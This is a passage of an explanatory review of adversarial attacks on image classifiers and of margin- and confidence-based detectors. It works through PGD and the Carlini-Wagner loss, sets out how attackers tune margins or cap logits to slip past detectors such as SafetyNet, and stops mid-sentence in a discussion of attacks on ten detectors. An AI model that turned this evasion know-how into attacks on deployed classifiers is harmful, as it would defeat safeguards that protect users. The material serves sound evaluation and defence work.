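# Adversarial Examples with High Logit Margins, and Whether Margin-Based Detectors Can Be Trusted

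## Logits, margins and the detectors that read them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and picks one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute one number for each class and pick the class with the largest number. Many detectors use the gap between the two largest numbers to judge whether to trust a prediction, accepting it when the gap is large and flagging it when the gap is small. But someone who can alter the picture slightly can often make the classifier pick a wrong class with a large gap. Researchers have been attacking and repairing such detectors since at least 2017.

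### From logits to confidence

A *logit* is the raw score a network computes for a class. Suppose a three-class network, given a photograph, computes logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The *logit margin* is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. In the example, the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37, which give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The largest of these, 0.876, is the *confidence* of the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits raises the top one from 4 to 14 but leaves the margin and the confidence unchanged.

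The margin pins down the confidence only within a range, because the classes below the runner-up also take a share of the probability. With K classes and a margin of m, the confidence is lowest when all the losing classes tie, at 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−m). It is highest when there is a single serious rival and the rest are far behind, at just under 1 / (1 + e^−m). For ten classes this gives:

| Logit margin | Confidence, all rivals tied | Confidence, one rival only |
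|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

A picture with a margin of 3 can have a higher confidence than a picture with a margin of 5, so a detector that reads margins will not always agree with one that reads confidence. At large margins, confidence stops being informative. At a margin of 20, it is less than two parts in a hundred million below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) shows three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A standard network labels each of them a radio with confidence 1, although their logits differ widely.

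The *input margin*, by contrast, is the size of the smallest change to the picture that would change the predicted class. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, note that nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks in general, so researchers run an attack that looks for the nearest change of class and use the distance it finds as an upper bound.

If logits were linear functions of the pixels, the input margin between cat and dog would be the gap between their logits divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. This assumes pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit on how much any one pixel can change. If the sum were 100, the cat's lead of 2.0 would correspond to an input margin of 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the sum were 1,000, the input margin would be about half a step.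 In a deep network, the slope relating the two margins also varies from one picture to the next, so a large logit margin does not by itself imply a large input margin. In some networks, ranking pictures by either margin gives nearly the same order, a property that Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency. For some networks, one can also prove a lower bound on the input margin, called a certificate.

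### Someone else chooses the picture

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed, usually within a size limit called the *perturbation budget* (ε), so that a classifier mislabels it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes untargeted attacks, where any wrong class will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker picks the class in advance. The most common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the maximum norm (L∞), so no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Other work limits the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

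In the linear example, the cat logit starts 2.0 above the dog logit. With a slope of 100 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the gap by 3.1, which puts the dog 1.1 ahead. With a slope of 1,000, the attacker can shift it by 31, which puts the dog 29 ahead. Real networks are not linear, but the steepness that makes them easy to fool also makes them easy to fool by a wide margin.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. A *white-box* attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A *black-box* attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the scores (a score-based attack) or only the predicted class (a decision-based attack).

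The standard white-box method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. In its L∞ form it goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus some random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. Compute its gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that would raise the loss.
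3. Move every pixel by one fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget, or the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new picture, for a set number of rounds.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, for instance, Kalita and Singh (2026) used ten rounds with steps of ε/4, enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. The procedure doesn't stop when the predicted class changes. The loss keeps rising as the probability of the true class drops from 0.1 to 0.001, so the remaining rounds push that class further down. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen class, which pushes its logit above all the others. Other attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds, so they end just past the boundary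 between the classes, with a margin close to zero. Whether an adversarial example has a small or a large margin therefore depends largely on which attack produced it.

The main defence that works on the classifier itself is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It helps, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *Learning to Verify* that the protection may depend on the attacks used in training and that accuracy on ordinary pictures may fall. Some attacks also still succeed, which is one reason for wanting a detector. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested correctly classified 92% of unaltered test pictures and 68% under attack at 8/255.

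### How to grade a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of inputs flagged among those that should be, and the *false positive rate* is the share flagged among those that should not be. Moving the threshold to raise the true positive rate tends to raise the false positive rate too, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other. Authors usually fix one and report the other, such as the true positive rate at 5% false positives or the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

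The *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the two rates against each other, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it as the probability that a randomly drawn input that should be flagged gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn input that should not. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector ranks the inputs almost exactly backwards.

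A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless when attacks are rare, because nearly all its alarms can be false. If one picture in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate raises about 51 alarms per thousand pictures, and at most one of them is real.

### Three jobs for one score

Researchers use the margin, or the confidence, for three different tasks. *Attack detection* means flagging pictures that someone has altered to fool the classifier. *Fragility detection* means flagging unaltered pictures that a small perturbation would cause the classifier to label differently. *Error detection* means flagging pictures the classifier gets wrong, for whatever reason. Readers can easily mistake reported success at one task for success at another, and Ngnawé and colleagues, who work on fragility, carefully distinguish the three.

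Detecting fragile inputs, detecting errors and detecting attacks are different tasks. A photograph of a cat that the network labels correctly, but with an input margin of 1/255, is fragile without being wrong or attacked. An odd photograph of a truck that the network labels a dog, even after any small change, is an error without being fragile. An adversarial example made from a cat photograph and pushed deep into the dog class is both attacked and wrong, but it need not be fragile, since a further small change may not restore the cat label. If it isn't fragile, even a detector that measures the input margin exactly would miss it.

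Confidence has a good record at detecting errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a simple baseline and measured an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. They cautioned that confidence is misleading on its own, since the network's mean confidence on the images it misclassified was still 80%, and a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. Confidence only tends to be lower on mistakes than on correct answers. This holds for natural test images because the network's mistakes there are mostly cases where the runner-up class scored nearly as high as the predicted one. The softmax doesn't guarantee this pattern, so it may not hold for images an attacker chooses.

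Kalita and Singh show how much this matters by testing the same score on two of the jobs with the same 14 CIFAR-10 networks. For detecting errors on unaltered pictures, confidence had an AUROC of 0.920 and the logit margin 0.921. They then ran PGD, without trying to evade any detector, and tested whether confidence could tell attacked pictures from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the networks gave the attacked picture higher confidence than the clean one in about 98 out of 100 pairs.

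### Three ways to set the threshold

The oldest detection rule is to flag inputs with low margins. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on protecting vision sensors, early confidence-based detectors were built on the assumption that adversarial perturbations reduce confidence. This is true of some attacks. *SafetyNet* (2017) gives the example of DeepFool, which adds just enough perturbation to change the label and so cannot give the wrong label high confidence. Ngnawé and colleagues found the same with another minimal attack. On one adversarially trained network, 99% of the adversarial examples had logit margins below about 0.06, while the threshold for flagging a picture as fragile was 11.04. They left attacks aimed at the detector for later work, so the result covers only attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

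Attackers who carry on do very well against this rule. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a low-confidence detector directly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 1,000 successful targeted adversarial examples in each of three training runs. The detector's AUROC was 0.027. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, it caught 0.5% of the attacks. At the threshold from their own calibration, 99.4% of the attacks got past it. Kalita and Singh found almost the same AUROC, 0.023, for an attack that ignored the detector. The networks and attacks differ, so the match is partly luck, but similar figures make sense because raising the wrong class's score both fools the classifier and evades a low-margin detector, so the attacker hardly needs to know that the detector exists.

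Reversing the rule, so that it *flags implausibly high margins*, would change the AUROC on that attack from 0.023 to 0.977. Ozbulak and colleagues built a version that reads the top logit instead of the margin. For each class, they take the top logits of correctly classified training pictures, find the quartiles, and set the limit at the upper quartile plus k times the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles for cat were 10 and 14 and k were 3, anything above 26 would count as an attack. With k = 3, the rule flagged at most 0.07% of genuine pictures across five combinations of dataset and network. But they acknowledge that a white-box attacker can evade it by capping the logit during the attack, and they offer it only as a first filter that needs little computation.

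Using both limits gives the rule that *accepts only a middle range*, where natural pictures mostly lie. This rule is much less strict than it sounds, because an attacker who can overshoot the range can also land in it, up to the rounding of pixel values. Suppose an attack within the budget can make the dog win by 29, and the detector accepts margins between 3 and 12. The attacker can gradually blend the original picture into the attacked one. Every blend is within the budget, and the dog's lead over its strongest rival changes continuously from negative to 29, so at some point it is 7. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) shapes all the logits of an adversarial example to resemble those of unaltered pictures, which makes the example even harder to detect this way.

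The cap and the copied logits are both *adaptive attacks*, designed with knowledge of both the detector and the classifier. A detector's results against weaker attacks are little evidence of how it will perform against someone who has read its description, and its inventors must try hard to break it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although nearly all had been published with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors.

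A threshold on the margin alone stops only an attacker whose budget is too small to reach the accepted range. More ambitious designs try to train the classifier so that this range is harder to reach, or add a second check that an input does not pass just by having a high margin. Evaluating any of these designs means asking whether a high margin still justifies trust when someone has chosen the input to produce it.

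## Attacks that raise the margin beyond that of natural images

To pass a rule that rejects low-margin inputs, an attacker only has to continue the same attack, raising the wrong class's logit somewhat further than changing the label requires. The rule's usefulness depends on whether the perturbation budget allows this extra increase.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier labels 32 × 32 colour pictures as cat or dog. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the classifier has 3,072 inputs. Its logits are linear in these inputs, and the cat and dog weights for each input differ by 0.02 on average, ignoring signs. One photograph of a cat has a logit margin of 1.

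An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε adds ε to every input whose weights favour dog and subtracts ε from every input whose weights favour cat. (Assume that no value hits 0 or 1 on the way.) Every input then pushes the gap in the same direction, and the total shift is

shift = ε × 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44 ε

At a budget of 8/255, the shift is 1.93. The first 1.00 cancels the cat's lead, and the other 0.93 becomes the dog's margin. At 16/255, the shift is 3.86, which raises the dog's margin to 2.86. Doubling the budget roughly triples the dog's margin because the attacker has to cancel the cat's lead only once.

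| Margin wanted for dog | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (the label changes) | 4.2/255 |
| 0.5 | 6.2/255 |
| 1 | 8.3/255 |
| 2 | 12.5/255 |
| 5 | 24.9/255 |

A detector that flags margins below 0.5 would stop attackers whose budget is between 4.2 and 6.2 brightness steps. An attacker with the usual budget of 8 steps gets past it with a margin almost as large as the original cat image's.

The shift is so large because thousands of small changes add up. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because most of its changes cancel. If all the weight differences are equally large, moving each input up or down by 8/255 at random typically produces a shift of about 0.035. The attacker's shift is about 55 times larger, which is the square root of 3,072, the number of inputs.

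Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this near-linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. In their calculation, as in the one above, an attacker can move the output by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight. A larger picture increases n without changing the budget ε. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many as a 32 × 32 picture, so with the same average weight the shift at ε = 8/255 would be 94 instead of 1.93. Networks for larger pictures may well have smaller weights per input, but even if the weights shrank by a factor of seven, just enough to keep the effect of random noise constant, the shift would be 13.5.

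Real networks are not exactly linear, so the arithmetic holds only approximately for them. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated political video, shows how closely it holds. It compares each clip's margin (the distance of its score from the detector's threshold) with the attack's reach (how far the attack can move that score). A generated clip stays flagged if its margin is at least as large as the reach. Each clip's margin and its reach at 1 gray level (one brightness step) were enough to predict, to within 11 percentage points, the share of clips that an attack of 4 gray levels would break. This was true both for generated clips altered to look real and for real clips altered to look generated. The test used only 199 clips, but the result suggests that reach grows fairly regularly with the attack's budget. For the detector STREAM, the median budget needed to get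 a generated clip past it was 0.08 gray levels, less than the smallest change a pixel can undergo.

In the linear example, the cat's original margin and the dog's final margin can't add up to more than the full shift, which is 1.93 for a budget of 8/255. A detector that flags every margin below 1.93 would therefore catch every successful attack within that budget, but it would also flag the unaltered cat, whose margin is 1.

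*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies this idea to deep networks. Its detector estimates how steep the network is near each picture and flags the picture if its margin is too small for a declared budget. The evaluation included an attacker who knew this rule and searched for the largest wrong-class margin. On CIFAR-10, no attack both changed the label and escaped detection. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attacks succeeded at both against one version of the detector and at most 0.9% against another. By contrast, Vashagh and Razavi-Far got 99.4% of their successful attacks past a low-confidence detector.

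Much of the difference probably comes from how the two detectors set their thresholds. A detector can work if its threshold is based on how much an attacker can raise the margin, but it must then reject every natural image with a margin below that threshold. In a steep network, where small input changes can shift the margin a lot, that may be most natural images. In its developers' tests, a more cautious estimate of steepness raised this detector's false positives by up to 7.3 percentage points. The threshold also depends on the declared budget, so the rule does not cover an attacker who exceeds that budget.

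### The Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD raises the wrong class's margin as a side effect of running for a fixed number of rounds. Carlini and Wagner designed a family of attacks in which the margin is a setting. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains, they replaced a search under constraints with the minimization of a single sum. In the L2 version, the attacker picks a target class and minimizes

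(size of the change)² + c × max(R − T, −κ)

T is the logit of the target class on the altered image, and R is the highest logit among the other classes. The constant c sets how heavily the attacker weights the logits relative to the size of the change.

Suppose the target is dog and κ is 5. On the unaltered picture, the dog's logit is 2 and the cat's is 4, so R − T is 2. After some rounds, the dog's logit is 6 and the best rival's is 3, so R − T is −3 and the network already classifies the picture as a dog. With κ = 0, the second term would have stopped falling as soon as the two logits tied. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the dog leads by 5. If the lead grows further, the term stays at −5, so only the size of the change still matters, and reducing it draws the picture back towards the original. The attack therefore tends to end with a margin close to κ, even though κ is formally only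 a minimum.

A larger κ requires a larger change to the input. In the linear example, where the clean margin is 1, the required change is proportional to 1 + κ, so reaching a wrong-class margin of 5 takes six times the change needed to reach the boundary.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely known package of attacks, calls κ "confidence" and defines it as the logit margin an example must reach for the attack to succeed. The name can mislead, because a "confidence" of 5 in an experiment run with such software is a logit margin of 5, which for ten classes means a softmax confidence between 0.943 and 0.993. The report also describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, because it normally has to search for a good value of c as well.

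Researchers choose κ according to what they are testing. The 2019 review points out that at κ = 0, a further slight perturbation may undo the attack. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) used values of 0.01, 1 and infinity; at infinity, the second term never levels off. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) broke ten detection methods, using a loss chosen to suit each detector.

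An attacker can also reach a middle range of accepted margins by setting κ, which is more direct than blending two pictures. If the detector in the linear example accepts margins from 0.5 to 2, the attacker can aim for 0.7. That takes a shift of 1.7, or 7.1 brightness steps out of a budget of 8. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the attacker sets κ to 0.7, and the size term keeps the margin near that value. The detector for the generative classifiers also had two limits, since it flagged scores in either tail of the normal distribution of scores. Its developers tested it with a modified attack loss designed to pass both limits.

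An attacker can also include the detector's threshold in the loss. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this for detectors that output a probability p that an image is fake and flag it if p exceeds a threshold τ. It defines the margin as the log-odds of p, log(p / (1 − p)), minus the log-odds of τ. Suppose a fake image has p = 0.9, and so log-odds of 2.20. If τ is 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, the attacker must lower the image's log-odds by 2.20, plus whatever safety margin κ the attacker wants. If the operator lowers τ to 0.1, the attacker must lower them by 4.39, plus κ. The stricter threshold adds a constant to the margin, so the gradient with respect to the pixels stays the same.

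### Stopping at the boundary or spending the whole budget

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether adversarial images have low or high margins, mostly because some experiments use minimum-distance attacks, which stop at the decision boundary, while others run attacks that use the full perturbation budget.

*Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares both sorts of attack on the same network. It defines prediction confidence as the logit margin, the top logit minus the second. Across 500 clean photographs and their attacked versions, margins were low for two attacks that make very small changes, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) and the elastic-net attack. They were high for PGD with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The paper concludes that stronger perturbations produce higher confidence. This holds for the attacks tested, but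 an attacker with a large budget can still choose a small margin. In a network whose logits change steeply with the input, even a small budget may be enough to produce a large margin. Kalita and Singh's AUROC of 0.37 for confidence, which is worse than guessing, came from a budget of only 2/255.

In the same study, a small network given only the classifier's logits distinguished clean ImageNet pictures from DDN attacks with 75.8% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. For the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 1, the accuracy fell to 60.6%. This drop is what one would expect when the attacker aims for slightly more margin than is needed to cross the decision boundary, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

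PGD was the easiest attack to detect, despite its high margins. Four older detectors that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison detected it with 95.6% to 99.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The most accurate of the four looks for statistical traces in the pixels, using a method developed to find hidden messages in images. An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget leaves more of these traces. However, PGD in this test was designed only to fool the classifier, not to hide the traces.

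### Logits that no photograph reaches

An attack that can change an image by any amount can raise the margin far above that of any photograph. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem first published their arctic fox pictures in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) and reused them in their 2019 paper on logit thresholds. They used a standard ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into the thousand ImageNet classes. The logits are approximate.

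| Picture | Predicted class | Top logit | Second logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Arctic fox | 20 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Attacked | Radio | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Attacked, further | Radio | 500 | 12 | 1 |
| Attacked, furthest | Radio | 4,000 | 40 | 1 |

For comparison, the highest logit this network produced for any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23.

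The confidence column doesn't show these differences in margin because the softmax saturates. Confidence rounds to 1 at a margin of 90 and also at 3,960. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked 1,000 images for 100 iterations each, using the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGS, a relative of PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40. The average confidence reached 100% within a few iterations, while the top logit kept rising.

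Saturation also hinders attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy. For the target class, this gradient is proportional to 1 minus the class's confidence, so it shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the logit itself avoids this problem. The 2018 attack used the logit gradient, although Ozbulak and colleagues say they chose it for speed.

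The extra margin may help an attacker who can't see inside the target network. In the 2018 experiments, researchers made images to fool one network and checked whether they also fooled a second. The share that did kept rising long after the first network's confidence had reached 100%. But the researchers discarded every image that had not fooled the second network after 500 rounds, which weakens the evidence because the share was bound to end at 100%. They also set no limit on the total change to each image, so heavier damage to the images may explain part of the rise.

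An attack can also produce huge logits with only modest confidence. Raising the logits of two wrong classes together gave a photograph of an apple top logits of about 523 and 522, with the third-highest at 14. The network's confidence in its answer, again "radio", was only 0.57, so low confidence does not show that an attack was weak. A rule based on the margin would flag this picture as uncertain, while one based on the top logit would flag it as impossible.

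None of these attacks had a tight perturbation budget. In 2018, the attack only had to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. In the 2019 experiments, I-FGS caps the change to each pixel, but Ozbulak and colleagues don't give the cap's value. The Carlini-Wagner attack penalizes the size of the change without capping it. In the 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues remark that adding a distance term would make the perturbation subtler and leave the logits the same. That might hold for a penalty, which an attacker can outweigh, but it can't hold in general for a hard limit. In a linear network with 150,528 inputs, reaching a margin of 3,960 within 8/255 would take an average weight difference of at least 0.84, 42 times the value in the example above. The fox pictures show what optimization can do to a network, but they are poor evidence about attacks limited to 8/255.

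Logits this extreme are easy to catch with the 2019 paper's rule, which puts a ceiling on the top logit at k interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The choice of k sets the share of genuine pictures it flags by mistake:

| k | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
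| 3 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.009% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest k with no false alarms | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| "Space covered" at that k | 26% | 68% | 75% | 79% | 89% |

MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. These false-alarm rates are very low. However, the researchers chose the smallest k that gave no false alarms on the training and test pictures combined, so new pictures could still cause false alarms.

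To calculate "space covered" in the last row, Ozbulak and colleagues took the highest logit that any of their attacks reached for each class, subtracted the threshold, divided by that highest logit, and averaged the results across classes. At 89%, the threshold stood on average at 11% of the highest logit the attacks reached. They describe the figure as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but they calculated it without counting adversarial examples. If the threshold is 26 and the strongest attack reaches 260, the covered space is 90%, yet an attack that stops at 25 always evades the detector. If a longer run of the attack reaches 2,600, the covered space rises to 99% although the detector hasn't changed.

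The highest attainable logit increased with resolution, by a factor of 7 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and by a factor of 200 from MNIST to ImageNet. The number of inputs increases by factors of about 4 and 192, respectively. The linear argument predicts growth of this kind, but the networks also differ, so the match is loose.

The paper concedes that an attacker can defeat the rule by capping the logit, but argues that it is unfair to the defender to assume the attacker knows the defence, and that a ceiling on logits at least narrows the attacker's search. The ceiling does narrow the search, but it excludes only results that an attacker has little reason to want, since a margin of 10 is enough to produce a wrong label and takes less change to the picture than a margin of 4,000.

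Many ordinary attacks stay under the ceiling without being designed to. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) measured average top logits on MNIST of 16.5 for genuine digits, 10.8 for the basic iterative method (another name for I-FGS), 8.8 for its single-step version and 3.4 for DeepFool, which stops at the boundary. The paper suggests this is because an attack can raise its target's softmax score more easily by pushing the other logits down than by pushing the target's logit up. A target logit of 10 with every rival at −5 gives a margin of 15 and a confidence of almost exactly 1, and a ceiling of 26 on the top logit would not catch it. A ceiling on the margin could, but the attacker can then set κ just below that ceiling.

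### Earlier results on confident mistakes

The idea of going well past the decision boundary is older than the work on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments as a sign that the subject was well established before 2014.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that an attacker should push the classifier's score as far as possible to the wrong side while keeping the change within a maximum distance. Earlier researchers had looked for inputs that only just crossed the boundary, which a defender could stop by moving the threshold slightly. They demonstrated the stronger attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and on detectors of malicious PDF files. In the digit experiment, the attacker could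 change a 784-pixel image by 5,000 gray levels in total, or about 6 per pixel, and continued changing it after the classifier had labeled the 3 as a 7.

Biggio and colleagues also noted that a search guided only by the classifier's score can enter regions where the classifier had no training data and its score means little, and can get stuck there before crossing the decision boundary. They therefore added a term, the mimicry component, that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples. This term makes evasion more likely but may require more changes to reach the same score.

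A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, measured how confident deep networks were in their wrong answers. Its fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, and another misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 pictures with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. In the best-known example, a network classified a picture of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence, then classified the perturbed picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The MNIST perturbations were large by later standards. The paper justified their size by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, so a classifier ought to tolerate changes within a range half as wide as the full pixel scale.

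Adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. The same paper reports that a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but with low confidence. However, such networks generalized poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

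Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that networks also give high-confidence labels to images that people can't recognize as anything. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that confidence need not fall with distance from the training data in networks built from rectified linear units, the most common building block. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of input space. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the two highest logits normally grows in proportion to the multiplier, so confidence approaches 1. Pixel values have a maximum, however, so an actual picture can't be scaled indefinitely.

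*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image as much as possible without changing the network's answer. In its CIFAR-10 examples, a ResNet-18 network kept the original label with a confidence of about 1.0 even when the image looked like pure noise. Any rule that flags only low confidence would accept these images. A detector that used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, to compare the network's internal features with those of training images also flagged none of them.

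## Attacks that target the classifier and a separate detector together

An adversarial image with a high margin for the wrong class passes a test that rejects low margins, but creating that margin may also cause unusual activity inside the network. A second detector that looks for this activity could catch images that the margin test accepts. *SafetyNet* combined the two tests in 2017, after its designers found that examples that evaded their internal detector tended to have low confidence.

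### SafetyNet's two tests

The first test takes the outputs of a late layer of the classifier and replaces each one with a coarse code. In the simplest version, the code is 1 if the output is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A support vector machine, which is itself a trained classifier, then compares the layer's full code with stored codes from genuine and attacked images. Each stored code contributes a learned weight times exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two codes. If they differ in 20 positions, d² is 20, and with σ = 1 the exponential is about 0.00005. Most small changes to the image therefore leave the detector's score almost unchanged, and an attacker has hardly any gradient to follow.

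The second test divides the second-highest softmax probability by the highest and rejects the picture if the ratio is too large. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the ratio is exactly e^−m, where m is the logit margin. On CIFAR-10, the highest ratio allowed was 0.25, so the margin had to be at least ln 4, or 1.39. On ImageNet, the highest ratio allowed was 0.5, so the margin had to be at least 0.69.

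SafetyNet's designers ran attacks aimed at both the classifier and the activation detector, and counted the pictures that ended up with a wrong label and no flag. They did the same for a rival detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network attached to the classifier's inner layers. These are the shares for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | SafetyNet's detector | Same, plus margin test | Neural detector | Same, plus margin test |
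|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (few pixels changed) | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |

With SafetyNet's detector, the margin test removed at least half of the attacks that had evaded it. Their mean confidence was between 69% and 75%, compared with 95% for clean images. With the neural detector, the margin test removed only about 5% of the successful L0 and L2 attacks, whose mean confidence was slightly higher than that of clean images. So evading a detector doesn't always reduce an attack's margin. This was also true of SafetyNet's detector on ImageNet, where the margin test reduced the L0 attack's success rate only from 25.2% to 23.2%.

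### Evidence that a pair of tests is harder to evade

An image must pass both tests, so the pair can't be easier to evade than either test alone. The pair is much harder to evade only if most attacked images that pass one test fail the other. Suppose that, as an attacker pushes an image in one direction, the activation detector's score is 1 plus three times the wrong class's margin, and the detector flags scores above 4. It then accepts margins up to 1, while the margin test requires at least 1.39, so no image in that direction passes both. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and another combination of changes may raise the margin without disturbing the activations as much.

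A convincing test would require the attacker to find, within a fixed budget, an input that gets a wrong label, has a margin of at least 1.39 and passes the activation detector. *SafetyNet* describes no attack that also targets the margin threshold, so the table shows only how well the margin test catches attackers who ignore it, which is easier.

The comparison should also hold false positives constant. The margin test rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures beyond those the activation detector already rejected. The activation detector alone would also have caught more attacks, possibly as many as the pair, if its threshold had been lowered until it rejected as many clean pictures as the pair did.

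The attacks appear to have been weak. In the L2 attack on SafetyNet's CIFAR-10 detector, 70% of the pictures kept their correct label, even though the classifier had no special resistance to attack. Part of the reason may be that the attackers had to replace the hard thresholds with smooth approximations to get any gradient. SafetyNet's designers counted this difficulty as a strength, but it is one only if no better approximation or search exists.

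### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner put ten other detectors through attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- A *zero-knowledge* attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker also knows the detector, including its parameters.
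- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the detector's design and how its owner trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy, attacks the copy and hopes that the results carry over.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who just used a strong attack. When Carlini and Wagner reproduced the neural detector by Metzen and colleagues, it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against their own L2 attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pictures. A statistical test for distinguishing a set of attacked pictures from a set of clean ones failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 pictures.

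For the perfect-knowledge attacker, the main difficulty was getting the detector's score into the loss. Where the detector produced a logit D, positive for "adversarial", they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class with the logit

(D + 1) × the highest of the ten ordinary logits

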